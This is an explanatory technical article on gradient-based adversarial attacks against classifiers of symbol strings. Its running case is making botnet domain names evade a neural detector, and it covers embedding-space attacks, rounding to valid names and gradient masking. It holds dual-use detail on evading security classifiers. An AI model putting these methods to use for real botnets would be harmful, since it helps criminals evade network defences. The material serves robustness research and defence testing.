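# PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HotFlip attacks on classifiers of discrete symbols

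## Classifiers that read symbols, and what an attacker may change

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers read strings of symbols. Spam filters read words, malware detectors read the bytes of files, and network monitors read the characters of domain names. Most recent ones are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. As with networks that recognise images, a small, well-chosen change to an input can make them give the wrong answer, often with high confidence. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the procedure that finds it an attack.

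The best-known attacks come from work on images, where an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Carlini-Wagner attack both build an adversarial example from many such small adjustments. An attacker can't make the letter "b" slightly more like an "a", so attacks on classifiers of symbols either run the image attacks on numbers inside the network and convert the result back into a string, or use a method such as HotFlip, which swaps whole symbols from the start. Which approach works best depends a good deal on what the attacker may change.

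Attacks on text classifiers are older than any of these methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find adversarial examples, and for some years afterwards most of the research concerned images. Research on text followed slowly, and *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks that alter single words or characters, covers one attack from 2016, two from 2017 and six from 2018. *HotFlip* appeared in 2017, and in 2018 Kreuk and colleagues used a gradient attack from image research against networks that read the raw bytes of programs. *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*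 (Ebrahimi, 2019), a thesis by HotFlip's first author, still described the literature as largely about images.

### From a string to numbers

A network computes with real numbers, so its first layer replaces each symbol of the input string with a vector of $d$ real numbers, called the symbol's embedding. The layer looks up each embedding in a table $W$, which has one row for every symbol of the alphabet, the finite set of symbols that may appear at a position. Training sets the numbers in $W$ along with the rest of the network's weights.

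The lookup is equivalent to a multiplication. Write the $i$-th symbol as a one-hot vector $x_i$, which has one entry for each symbol of the alphabet: a 1 at the symbol's own place and 0 everywhere else. Then

$$e_i = x_i^{\top} W$$

is the embedding of that symbol. Take an alphabet of three letters with two numbers each: a = (0.2, 0.9), b = (0.3, −0.4), c = (−0.8, 0.1). The one-hot vector for "b" is (0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the table returns (0.3, −0.4).

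An attack also needs a direction to move in, which it gets from the loss. The loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. A common choice is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.01 when $p$ is 99% and 4.6 when $p$ is 1%. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

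A symbol's index in the embedding table cannot be meaningfully increased by a small amount. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* that differentiating the loss with respect to such an input gives a gradient of zeros. The layers after the embedding lookup work on real numbers, however, so the loss has a useful gradient with respect to the embedding $e_i$. This gradient, $\partial L/\partial e_i$, shows which small shift of the embedding raises the loss fastest.

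Almost no point in the embedding space corresponds to a real input. Suppose the gradient in the toy example points towards a larger second number, and the attacker moves "b" from (0.3, −0.4) to (0.3, 0.1). The network can process that vector and may well misclassify it, but no letter has that embedding. The nearest letter is still "b", so rounding to the nearest letter undoes the attack.

The one-hot vector offers another way in. By the chain rule,

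$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i},$$

which is a vector with one entry per symbol of the alphabet. Comparing its entries gives an estimate of which replacement symbol would raise the loss most, and every candidate is a real symbol. PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on text work with the gradient at the embeddings, HotFlip with the gradient at the one-hot vectors.

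### What the attacker knows

All three methods are white-box attacks because they need gradients. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. All three are also evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model in use but leave the model unchanged. Poisoning attacks corrupt the training data or the model itself.

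In *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) use this threat model to test 32 attacks on detectors of botnet domain names, the fullest single comparison of such attacks. Their attacker can see everything about the detector, including every weight, but cannot change it. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

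Real attackers rarely see the gradients of a deployed detector, and Drichel and colleagues agree that such access would be very unusual. A white-box test is a worst case, so a high success rate in it does not translate directly into danger on a live network. The result is still somewhat informative, since an attacker without access can often achieve some of the same success. Yefet and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the attacker queries the target model for labels, trains an imitation on them, attacks the imitation, and tries the results on the original.

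In the taxonomy's terms, these attacks occur at the deployment stage, target the system's integrity, require control over the test inputs and assume full knowledge of the system. NIST (2026) released a draft successor for comment on 9 November 2026. The draft shifts the focus to agents (AI systems that take actions) but still classifies attacks by stage, goal, capability and knowledge.

### Measuring change and success

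Two distances serve for embeddings. If $\delta$ is the list of all changes to the numbers that represent a string, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|.$$

The $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, to which every change contributes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the size of the largest single change, so an attacker under an $L_\infty$ limit can shift every number by up to that limit.

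The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It can differ sharply from distance in the embedding space, so a limit on one is a poor substitute for a limit on the other. In the toy example, the failed attack moved the embedding by 0.5 but produced an edit distance of 0 after rounding. Replacing "b" with "c" has an edit distance of 1 and moves the embedding by 1.2.

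Security studies often measure an attack's success by the false-negative rate, the share of malicious inputs that the classifier passes as benign. Others report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the error the attacker wanted. Yefet and colleagues changed a model's prediction to any wrong answer in up to 94% of cases, and to a specific wrong answer they had chosen in up to 89%. The two rates are not interchangeable. If a detector already misses 10% of malicious inputs, its false-negative rate will be 10% under an attack that does nothing, but the attack's success rate will be zero if it is computed only on inputs that the model first classified correctly.

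Both rates are also used to test defences. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the model during training and adds the resulting adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. A model trained this way is called hardened, and a normally trained one is called undefended. According to Vassilev and colleagues, stronger attacks in training produce a more resilient model, but the method takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. For symbolic inputs, the defender can train on perturbed embeddings or on finished strings.

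### Three kinds of constraint

Three kinds of rules limit what an attacker may submit, and without them the attack would be easy. Studies do not always distinguish between the three. Validity rules determine which strings count as inputs. Distance limits cap how far the altered string may be from the original. Preservation rules require the altered string to keep whatever gave the attacker a reason to disguise the original.

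Film reviews show why preservation matters. Suppose a network labels reviews as positive or negative, and an attacker replaces "good" with "bad". The label flips, but the network has made no mistake, because the opinion has flipped too. A successful attack has to change the label and leave the opinion alone, and no program can check that reliably, so researchers use substitutes. As *OutFlip* (2021) sets out the word-level version of HotFlip, a swap from word $w_a$ to word $w_b$ must satisfy

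$$\mathrm{sim}(w_a, w_b) \ge T_{\mathrm{sim}} \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{POS}(w_a) = \mathrm{POS}(w_b),$$

that is, the words must be similar enough and belong to the same part of speech. These conditions can let through exactly the swaps they are meant to stop. Roth and colleagues note that antonyms such as "fast" and "slow" often lie close together in a word-embedding space, and both are adjectives. Text attacks usually limit the number of changes as well, in the hope that a human reader will notice nothing odd.

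Edits to program code can preserve its behavior exactly. Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec, a network that predicts a suitable name for a piece of code. For a Java method that sorts an array, it predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. When they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, it predicted "contains" with 99.97%. When they instead declared an unused variable named `upperhexdigits`, it predicted "escape" with 100%. Neither edit affects what the program does. Validity is strict here, since the altered code must still compile, but the attacker has a very wide choice of variable names. A human reviewer might find `ttypes` a strange name for an array, but that counts against the attack only if someone reads the code.

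A malware file must remain a working, harmful program after the attacker modifies it, and changing an arbitrary byte could easily break it. According to Drichel and colleagues, Kreuk and colleagues avoided this problem by appending new bytes to the file and choosing only those bytes to mislead the detector. The attacker leaves the original bytes alone but can set the new ones almost freely. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks taken directly from continuous domains tend to produce infeasible examples in security applications like this one, which makes validity the main constraint on the attacker.

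### The running case: domain names for botnets

A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The infected computers, or bots, must find the controlling server, and a fixed address would be easy to block. Many botnets therefore use a domain generation algorithm, which produces a long series of pseudo-random domain names. The operator runs the same algorithm and registers a few of the names in advance. The bots look up one name after another until they find one that exists. Since the operator needs only a few working names, a defender has to block all of them.

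Those failed lookups reveal the bots, and a classifier can label each name as generated or benign. Drichel and colleagues attacked a residual network, a common deep architecture, whose only input is the part of a name that its owner has to register, such as "example" in "www.example.com". Earlier work had found that classifiers of full names relied on incidental features, so an attacker could evade them just by adding "www." or changing the ending.

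The malicious names came from DGArchive, a collection of 136 million names from 111 reverse-engineered algorithms. For benign names, the researchers recorded one month of failed lookups at RWTH Aachen University in October and November 2017. Keeping only the registrable part of each name reduced about 35 million distinct full names to roughly 125,000. The balanced dataset held about 250,000 names, with at most 2,350 malicious names from each of 84 algorithms. The researchers trained five classifiers on different splits of this dataset, each with 75% for training, 5% for validation and 20% for testing, and attacked each classifier only with malicious names from its own test portion. They kept a second benign source, 373 million failed lookups at Siemens from April 2019, for a final trial on real traffic.

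Every name is padded to 63 symbols, the maximum length. Each symbol, including padding, is represented by an embedding of 128 numbers, so a name is a point in a space of 8,064 dimensions. With that many dimensions, changing every number by 0.01 gives a perturbation with an $L_\infty$ size of 0.01 but an $L_2$ size of about 0.9.

Drichel and colleagues assume an operator who already has a generation algorithm and wants to transform its output. They set four goals for the transformation:

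1. The resulting names should fool the classifier.
2. They should be syntactically valid and follow the rules that registrars commonly impose.
3. They should be unregistered, preferably under many different endings such as .com.
4. Different starting names should give different results, with few duplicates.

The second goal is a precise validity constraint. A name may contain only letters, digits and hyphens, may not begin or end with a hyphen, and may not have hyphens in both the third and fourth positions unless it is a properly encoded international name. The third and fourth goals matter because a name that somebody else owns, or that the attack has already produced, is useless to the operator. The false-negative rate does not measure this, so the study also measures the share of names that both fool the classifier and are new.

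None of the goals requires the new name to resemble the old one. Random characters have no meaning to preserve, and ordinary users never see the lookups, so Drichel and colleagues set no limit on how much the name can change. They argue that a limit would mislead defenders, because a classifier hardened against small changes could still be fooled by the same attack when larger changes are allowed.

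## PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on the embedding layer

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack change embeddings the same way they change the pixels of an image. Let $e$ be all the embeddings of a string joined into one list (8,064 numbers for a domain name), and let $\delta$ be the changes to them. Both attacks produce a list $e+\delta$ that the attacker still has to round to a string. The list includes the embeddings of the padding, so an attack can also alter positions beyond the end of the name.

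### Projected gradient descent

PGD tries to raise the loss $L$ as far as possible within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(e+\delta).$$

The attack became standard after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to test networks and to train hardened ones. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so PGD climbs in small steps. At each step the attacker moves $\delta$ a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If that takes $\delta$ outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point, which is the "projection" in the name. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.)

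The fastest direction depends on the measure of distance. Since an $L_\infty$ limit lets every number change by up to $\varepsilon$, the best step moves them all by the full step size $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the current point, the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big).$$

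The projection is simple here: as Grezes (2023) writes it out in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, it cuts each number back to the permitted range separately. Under an $L_2$ limit, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$, and the projection shrinks the whole of $\delta$ if it has become too long:

$$\delta' = \delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta'\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta'\|_2}\right).$$

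In this example, the letter "b" from the toy alphabet starts at (0.3, −0.4), the gradient is (−0.3, 0.4) everywhere, the step size is 0.2 and the budget is 0.5. Each $L_\infty$ step adds (−0.2, 0.2). Three steps would give (−0.6, 0.6), which clipping reduces to (−0.5, 0.5). Each $L_2$ step adds (−0.12, 0.16), and after three steps the projection shrinks the total to (−0.3, 0.4). The $L_\infty$ attack ends at (−0.2, 0.1), which is closer to "c" than to "b", while the $L_2$ attack ends at (0, 0), where "b" is still the nearest letter. A budget of 0.5 thus allows more movement in $L_\infty$ than in $L_2$, and the gap widens with the number of dimensions. However, an $L_2$ attack can use its entire budget on one symbol, while an $L_\infty$ budget limits each coordinate separately.

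The attacker must also choose a step size. With $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, no coordinate can change by more than $T\alpha$, so very small steps may never reach the edge of the budget, while very large ones jump over the best points. On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size as a weakness of PGD. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that steps that small don't give better results. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget. It halves the step size when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving,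 and then continues from the best point so far.

An attack that only climbs the loss can get stuck at a poor local maximum. The usual remedy is to run it from several random points within the budget and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starts each and found many local maxima, nearly all with a similar loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better ones. More steps and starts still helped somewhat, as their hardened digit classifier kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) attacked an undefended digit classifier from five different random starts and measured accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%.

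All of this evidence comes from attacks on images with small budgets. If the budget covers the whole embedding space, a random start can be anywhere in it, and Drichel and colleagues note that the result then has little connection to the original name.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no budget. It seeks the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. That condition is either met or not met, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced it with a second term in the objective:

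$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(e+\delta).$$

The first term is the squared $L_2$ size of the change. The function $f$ is positive as long as the classifier is right, and the constant $c$ sets how heavily $f$ is weighted relative to the distance.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of $f$. The usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, did worst among those they tested, with perturbations up to three times larger than the best version needed. They traced the problem to its gradient, which is tiny near the original image and grows enormously on the way to the boundary, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole path. Their preferred $f$ uses logits, the raw scores $Z_k$ that a network computes for each class before it converts them to probabilities. For a target class $t$,

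$$f = \max\!\Big(\max_{k\ne t} Z_k - Z_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference measures how far the target class trails the strongest other class. It becomes negative when the target takes the lead, and $f$ stops falling once that lead reaches the confidence parameter $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack ends at the decision boundary, while a larger $\kappa$ requires the classifier to make a more confident mistake.

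The image version also includes a change of variables that keeps every pixel between black and white. Embeddings have no such natural limits, so the objective can keep the simpler form above. An ordinary optimiser can solve either version. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, because it reached equally good solutions faster than the alternatives.

With two classes the formula becomes very short. Let $z = Z_{\text{malicious}} - Z_{\text{benign}}$, so that the classifier's probability for "malicious" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. An attacker who wants a malicious name to pass as benign solves

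$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(z(e+\delta),\ -\kappa\big).$$

A network with a single output usually computes $z$ directly. When the attack reaches its margin, $z$ equals $-\kappa$, and the probability of "malicious" is $1/(1+e^{\kappa})$. This probability is 50% for $\kappa = 0$, 1% for $\kappa = 4.6$ and about two in a million for $\kappa = 13$.

The cross-entropy loss for a malicious name is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and its gradient is

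$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla z.$$

Raising this loss is therefore the same as lowering $z$. PGD discards the factor $(1-p)$, since it uses only the sign or the direction of the gradient. So on a two-class detector, PGD takes the same steps with either loss, provided the computer doesn't round the gradient to zero. PGD and Carlini-Wagner differ in how they treat distance.

### Where each attack stops

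A simplified classifier shows the difference. Suppose that $z$ starts at 4, which means 98% "malicious", and falls by 2 for every unit of $L_2$ distance in the best direction. At distance $r$, the Carlini-Wagner objective with $\kappa = 0$ is

$$r^2 + c\,\max(4-2r,\ 0).$$

With $c = 1$ the minimum is at $r = 1$, where $z$ is still 2, so the attack has failed. With $c = 2$ the minimum is at $r = 2$, on the boundary. Raising $c$ further doesn't move the minimum, because $f$ can't go below zero and more distance only adds to the first term.

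On a real network, if $c$ is too high, the optimiser's first steps go wherever $f$ falls fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the final change is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore uses binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that works, raising $c$ after a failure and lowering it after a success. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimiser steps in each.

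On the simplified classifier, the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at $r = (4+\kappa)/2$, which is 8.5 for $\kappa = 13$. PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 50 continues to $r = 50$, where $z = -96$, because its objective doesn't penalize distance from the original within the budget. On a real network the loss may level off before PGD reaches the edge of the budget, but the objective still has no term that pulls the input back towards the original.

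Staying close to the original input is an advantage for images, where a large change would be visible, but not for domain names. There it can even hurt, because rounding may erase a small change. Drichel and colleagues give this as the reason the Carlini-Wagner attack does badly under some rounding methods.

A higher $\kappa$ helps somewhat, because the result can lose some of its margin and still fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner saw a similar benefit when they transferred adversarial images from one digit classifier to another trained on different data. The share that also fooled the second classifier rose steadily with $\kappa$ and came close to 100% at $\kappa = 20$. But even then, the attack seeks the smallest perturbation that reaches the margin, and its objective does not favour points near real symbols.

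### AutoAttack and its two-class version

Both attacks need tuning, and a badly tuned attack makes a classifier look safer than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to reduce this risk. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change, as Carlini-Wagner does. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the classifier's output scores but no gradients.

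One of the Auto-PGD versions uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form, for correct class $y$, it is

$$-\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{k\ne y} Z_k}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Because of the division, multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged. A two-class model has no third logit, however, so the loss is undefined. Putting the second-largest logit in its place doesn't work either: the ratio would then always be −1 or 1, with a gradient of zero. (The form that AutoAttack actually runs, which aims at particular wrong classes, needs a fourth logit as well.) A two-class version must therefore use some other loss here. Drichel and colleagues adapted the ensemble to their detector in an $L_2$ and an $L_\infty$ version, which they call BAT, for binary AutoAttack.

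### Settings in the domain-name study

Drichel and colleagues ran five attacks on the embeddings: PGD and binary AutoAttack under each of the two distances, and Carlini-Wagner in $L_2$. They tested each attack at ten strengths, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The table shows four of these strengths.

| Setting | Weakest | Fifth | Eighth | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ budget (PGD, binary AutoAttack) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1 |
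| $L_2$ budget (PGD, binary AutoAttack) | 0.5 | 5 | 32 | $\sqrt{63\times128}$ |
| Confidence parameter $\kappa$ (Carlini-Wagner) | 0 | 0.6 | 13 | 100 |

The largest budgets represent an attack without limits. The largest $L_2$ budget, about 89.8, is the length of a change that moves each of the 8,064 numbers by 1, so it matches the largest $L_\infty$ budget. Swapping a single character with HotFlip moved the embedding by 2.7 in $L_2$ and 0.57 in $L_\infty$ on average. The smallest budgets are well short of one typical swap, although an attack only has to move the embedding a little more than halfway to a new character for it to be rounded to that character.

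Drichel and colleagues ran PGD and Carlini-Wagner for 50 iterations and did not tune this number because the attacks already succeeded with it. Fifty iterations is reasonable for PGD but short for Carlini-Wagner, which in the original image experiments usually needed up to 1,000 steps to get within 5% of its best result. Carlini-Wagner still fooled the undefended detector on at least 98% of names before rounding, as did the other four attacks, but the changes it found may not have been the smallest possible.

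### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can also fail because the gradients are useless, even though adversarial examples are plentiful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls this gradient masking. Some defences cause it on purpose and others by accident.

Defensive distillation is a well-known case of vanishing gradients. The defender trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, divides the logits by a constant such as 100 during training, and removes the division afterwards. With a constant of 100, the final network's logits are about 100 times larger than normal. The probability of the correct class is then so close to 1 that the computer rounds the cross-entropy gradient to zero. In a two-class model with ordinary 32-bit numbers, this happens once the difference $z$ between the two logits passes about 17. The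 defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which works on the logits directly, succeeded on every image they tried, with changes only somewhat larger than those needed on a normal network.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Some of the defences contained a step with no usable gradient, much like an embedding lookup. The researchers kept that step when they ran the network but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. The hardened networks of Mądry and colleagues showed no sign of masking.

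The choice of loss alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. One defended image classifier that Croce and Hein tested kept 89% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0% with their new loss. Under the full AutoAttack, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 defended models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

A failed gradient attack doesn't show that a classifier is robust. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. They list several warning signs of gradient masking, including an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, a larger budget that doesn't help, and an attack without gradients that beats one with them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and argues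 for a way to measure it, because researchers who suspect masking currently have to design a stronger attack to check for it. Drichel and colleagues mention an easier test, which is to create adversarial examples on the undefended model and try them on the hardened one.

Their own results may include a case of gradient masking. On one of the five data splits, they hardened a detector by training it on perturbed embeddings. Before rounding, PGD in $L_\infty$ then got only 5% of malicious names past the detector, while Carlini-Wagner got 82% past it. Adversarial vectors therefore existed for most of the names, and PGD's largest budget covers the whole space, so PGD probably failed to find vectors within its reach. Either masked gradients or a poorly chosen step size would explain this.

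## Turning a perturbed vector back into symbols

Discretisation is the step that turns the perturbed vectors from PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack back into a valid string. The simplest method replaces each vector $v$ with the symbol whose embedding is nearest:

$$g(v)=\arg\min_{c} D(W_c, v).$$

Here $W_c$ is the row of the embedding table for symbol $c$, and $D$ is a distance measure. Kreuk and colleagues used this method with the $L_2$ distance to choose the bytes they appended to malware files. The method is fast, but nothing in the formula depends on the classifier, so the rounded string may no longer fool the classifier.

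### When rounding undoes an attack

Take one position of the string. Let $s$ be its original symbol, $\delta$ the shift that the attack has applied there, and $m$ the distance from $W_s$ to the nearest other embedding in the table. If $\|\delta\| < m/2$, rounding returns $s$. To see why, note that the shifted vector is at distance $\|\delta\|$ from $W_s$. For any other symbol $c$, the triangle inequality gives

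$$\|W_s+\delta-W_c\| \;\ge\; \|W_s-W_c\|-\|\delta\| \;\ge\; m-\|\delta\| \;>\; \|\delta\|,$$

so every other symbol is farther away than $s$. If the same holds at every position, the original string comes back, however confidently the network misclassified the vectors.

The argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, as long as the attacker uses the same distance to measure the shift and to round. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors and doesn't satisfy the inequality, but the angle between them does. If the attack turns a vector by less than half the angle to the nearest other symbol, rounding by cosine distance returns the original symbol.

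A larger shift doesn't guarantee a new symbol, because only movement towards another symbol counts. In $L_2$, symbol $c$ becomes nearer than $s$ only if

$$\delta\cdot(W_c-W_s) \;>\; \tfrac12\|W_c-W_s\|_2^2,$$

which means that the shift must pass the midpoint between the two embeddings. In a space of many dimensions, most of the movement can easily go sideways. A shift in a random direction in 128 dimensions typically has only about 9% of its length along the line to any given symbol. Gradients aren't random, but they point to where the loss rises fastest, and there may be no symbol there.

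The shift needed to change a token depends on how far apart the tokens are. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports these distances for BERT-tiny, a small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens (words and pieces of words). In $L_\infty$, the closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour. So if the attacker also rounds in $L_\infty$, no token can change with a budget below 0.015, and at least half can't change with a budget below 0.053. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that after one PGD step with a budget of 0.1, cosine rounding returned the original token at every position on all six tasks.

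Images have a mild form of the same problem because an image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) recommends larger perturbations or a higher confidence setting, and warns that these make the change more visible or the attack slower.

### A worked example

Suppose a string has one position and the alphabet has three symbols, with embeddings a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0) and c = (0, 2). The classifier computes the score $x_1 + 0.8x_2$ and labels the input benign if the score is above 0.5. The original symbol "a" scores 0, so the classifier flags it. Replacing it with either "b", which scores 1, or "c", which scores 1.6, would change the label to benign.

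The Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ moves to the nearest point on the decision boundary, about (0.305, 0.244), which is 0.39 from "a". The nearest other symbol, "b", is at distance 1 from "a". The shift is less than half that distance, so rounding returns "a".

PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4 raises both numbers by the full 0.4 and ends at (0.4, 0.4). The score there is 0.72, which fools the classifier by a clear margin, but the nearest symbol is still "a". The $L_2$ length of this shift is 0.57, more than half the distance to "b", but part of the movement is parallel to the border between the two symbols. In $L_2$, that border is the line $x_1 = 0.5$, and the attack has only reached $x_1 = 0.4$. With a budget of 1, PGD ends at (1, 1), which rounds to "b".

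A higher confidence parameter can rescue the Carlini-Wagner attack. In this example $\kappa$ is the amount by which the score must exceed 0.5, so the attack ends at

$$\frac{0.5+\kappa}{1.64}\,(1,\ 0.8).$$

The first number passes 0.5 once $\kappa$ is above 0.32, and the vector then rounds to "b".

| Attack | End point | Score before rounding | Nearest symbol | Score after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
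| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0$ | (0.305, 0.244) | 0.5 | a | 0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0.4$ | (0.549, 0.439) | 0.9 | b | 1 |
| PGD, budget 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.72 | a | 0 |
| PGD, budget 1 | (1, 1) | 1.8 | b | 1 |

Rounding is more likely to erase a Carlini-Wagner change in longer strings, because spreading the change over many positions reduces its total $L_2$ size. Suppose that ten such positions add their scores and the threshold stays at 0.5. The smallest successful change then moves each position by only 0.039. Rounding erases all of it unless $\kappa$ exceeds 7.7, and then all ten positions turn into "b", although one would have been enough. PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget avoids this problem because it can move every position by the full budget, however many there are. Real classifiers aren't linear and some positions matter more than others, so the change is spread less evenly in practice,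 but the Carlini-Wagner objective still favours spreading.

Rounding can also fail by producing a new string that doesn't fool the classifier. If we add a fourth symbol d = (0.3, 0.1) to the alphabet, with a score of 0.38, the output of the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ now rounds to "d". This changes the string, but the classifier still catches it. The half-distance argument doesn't cover this case, which can occur even after a large shift.

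*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) describes an adversarial vector that worked on language models that write out their reasoning, but lost its effect once the researchers replaced it with the nearest token. They tried without success to fix this by using $L_1$ and cosine distance, reducing the number of dimensions before rounding, and adding noise during the search so that the vector would tolerate some error. Rounding every few steps and continuing from the result didn't work either. By the half-distance argument, a search that moves too little between two roundings returns to the same token each time, which may be one reason frequent rounding didn't help.

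### Six ways to round a domain name

A domain name must have a definite length and follow the registrars' rules, and choosing the nearest symbol at each position doesn't guarantee either. The alphabet includes the padding symbol, written here as `~`, so rounding all 63 positions separately can put padding in the middle of a name. Cutting the name off at the first padding symbol fixes this, but the name may still begin or end with a hyphen.

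Drichel and colleagues therefore choose the length $\ell$ first and then restrict the symbols that each position can round to:

$$
\text{symbol}_i=\begin{cases}
\text{nearest letter or digit} & \text{if } i=1 \text{ or } i=\ell,\\
\text{nearest letter, digit or hyphen} & \text{if } 1<i<\ell,\\
\text{padding} & \text{if } i>\ell.
\end{cases}
$$

The last rule is that the third and fourth characters cannot both be hyphens. If both vectors round to a hyphen, the vector closer to the hyphen keeps it, and the other takes its second-closest symbol. The scheme thus turns any list of vectors into a valid name of any chosen length.

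There are two ways to choose the length. One, length cut-off, ends the name just before the first position that rounds to padding, but never makes it shorter than seven characters. If no position rounds to padding, the name has the full 63 characters. Suppose unrestricted rounding gives `kq--v-~t7~` followed by more symbols. The first padding is in position seven, so the length would be six, but the minimum raises it to seven. Position seven must then become its nearest letter or digit, say "e". If the fourth vector is closer to the hyphen than the third, the third becomes its second-nearest symbol, say "m". The result is `kqm-v-e`.

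The minimum length exists because very short names are often already taken. Drichel and colleagues base the figure on a worst case in which all registered .com names have the same length. In late 2023, .com, the largest ending, had 160.8 million registered names. A six-character name has 36 options for each of the first and last characters and 37 for each of the four between, which makes about 2.43 billion possible names. If every registered .com name had six characters, 6.6% of these would be taken. With seven characters, the share falls to 0.2%.

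Length cut-off discards everything the attack did after the first padding symbol, even though the attack changed vectors at all 63 positions. Length brute force uses them. It builds a name of every length from 7 to 63, runs the classifier on all 57, and keeps the one with the highest loss:

$$\ell=\arg\max_{7\le i\le 63} L\big(\text{name of length } i\big).$$

In the example, brute force would try `kqm-v-e`, then `kqm-v-et`, then `kqm-v-et7`, and so on. The cut-off name is always among the 57 candidates, so with the same vectors and distance measure, brute force never ends with a lower loss than the cut-off name. It can still produce more duplicates, because the loss doesn't depend on earlier names.

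Brute force also avoids the half-distance problem in a way that has little to do with the gradient. When the scheme extends the name past its original end, it has to turn the padding vectors there into letters, digits or hyphens, even if the attack never moved them. An attack that changed nothing would still try the original name at 57 lengths, cut short or continued with a run of mostly the same character. A success under length brute force may therefore be partly due to length alone, and the same trick would be useless on a film review.

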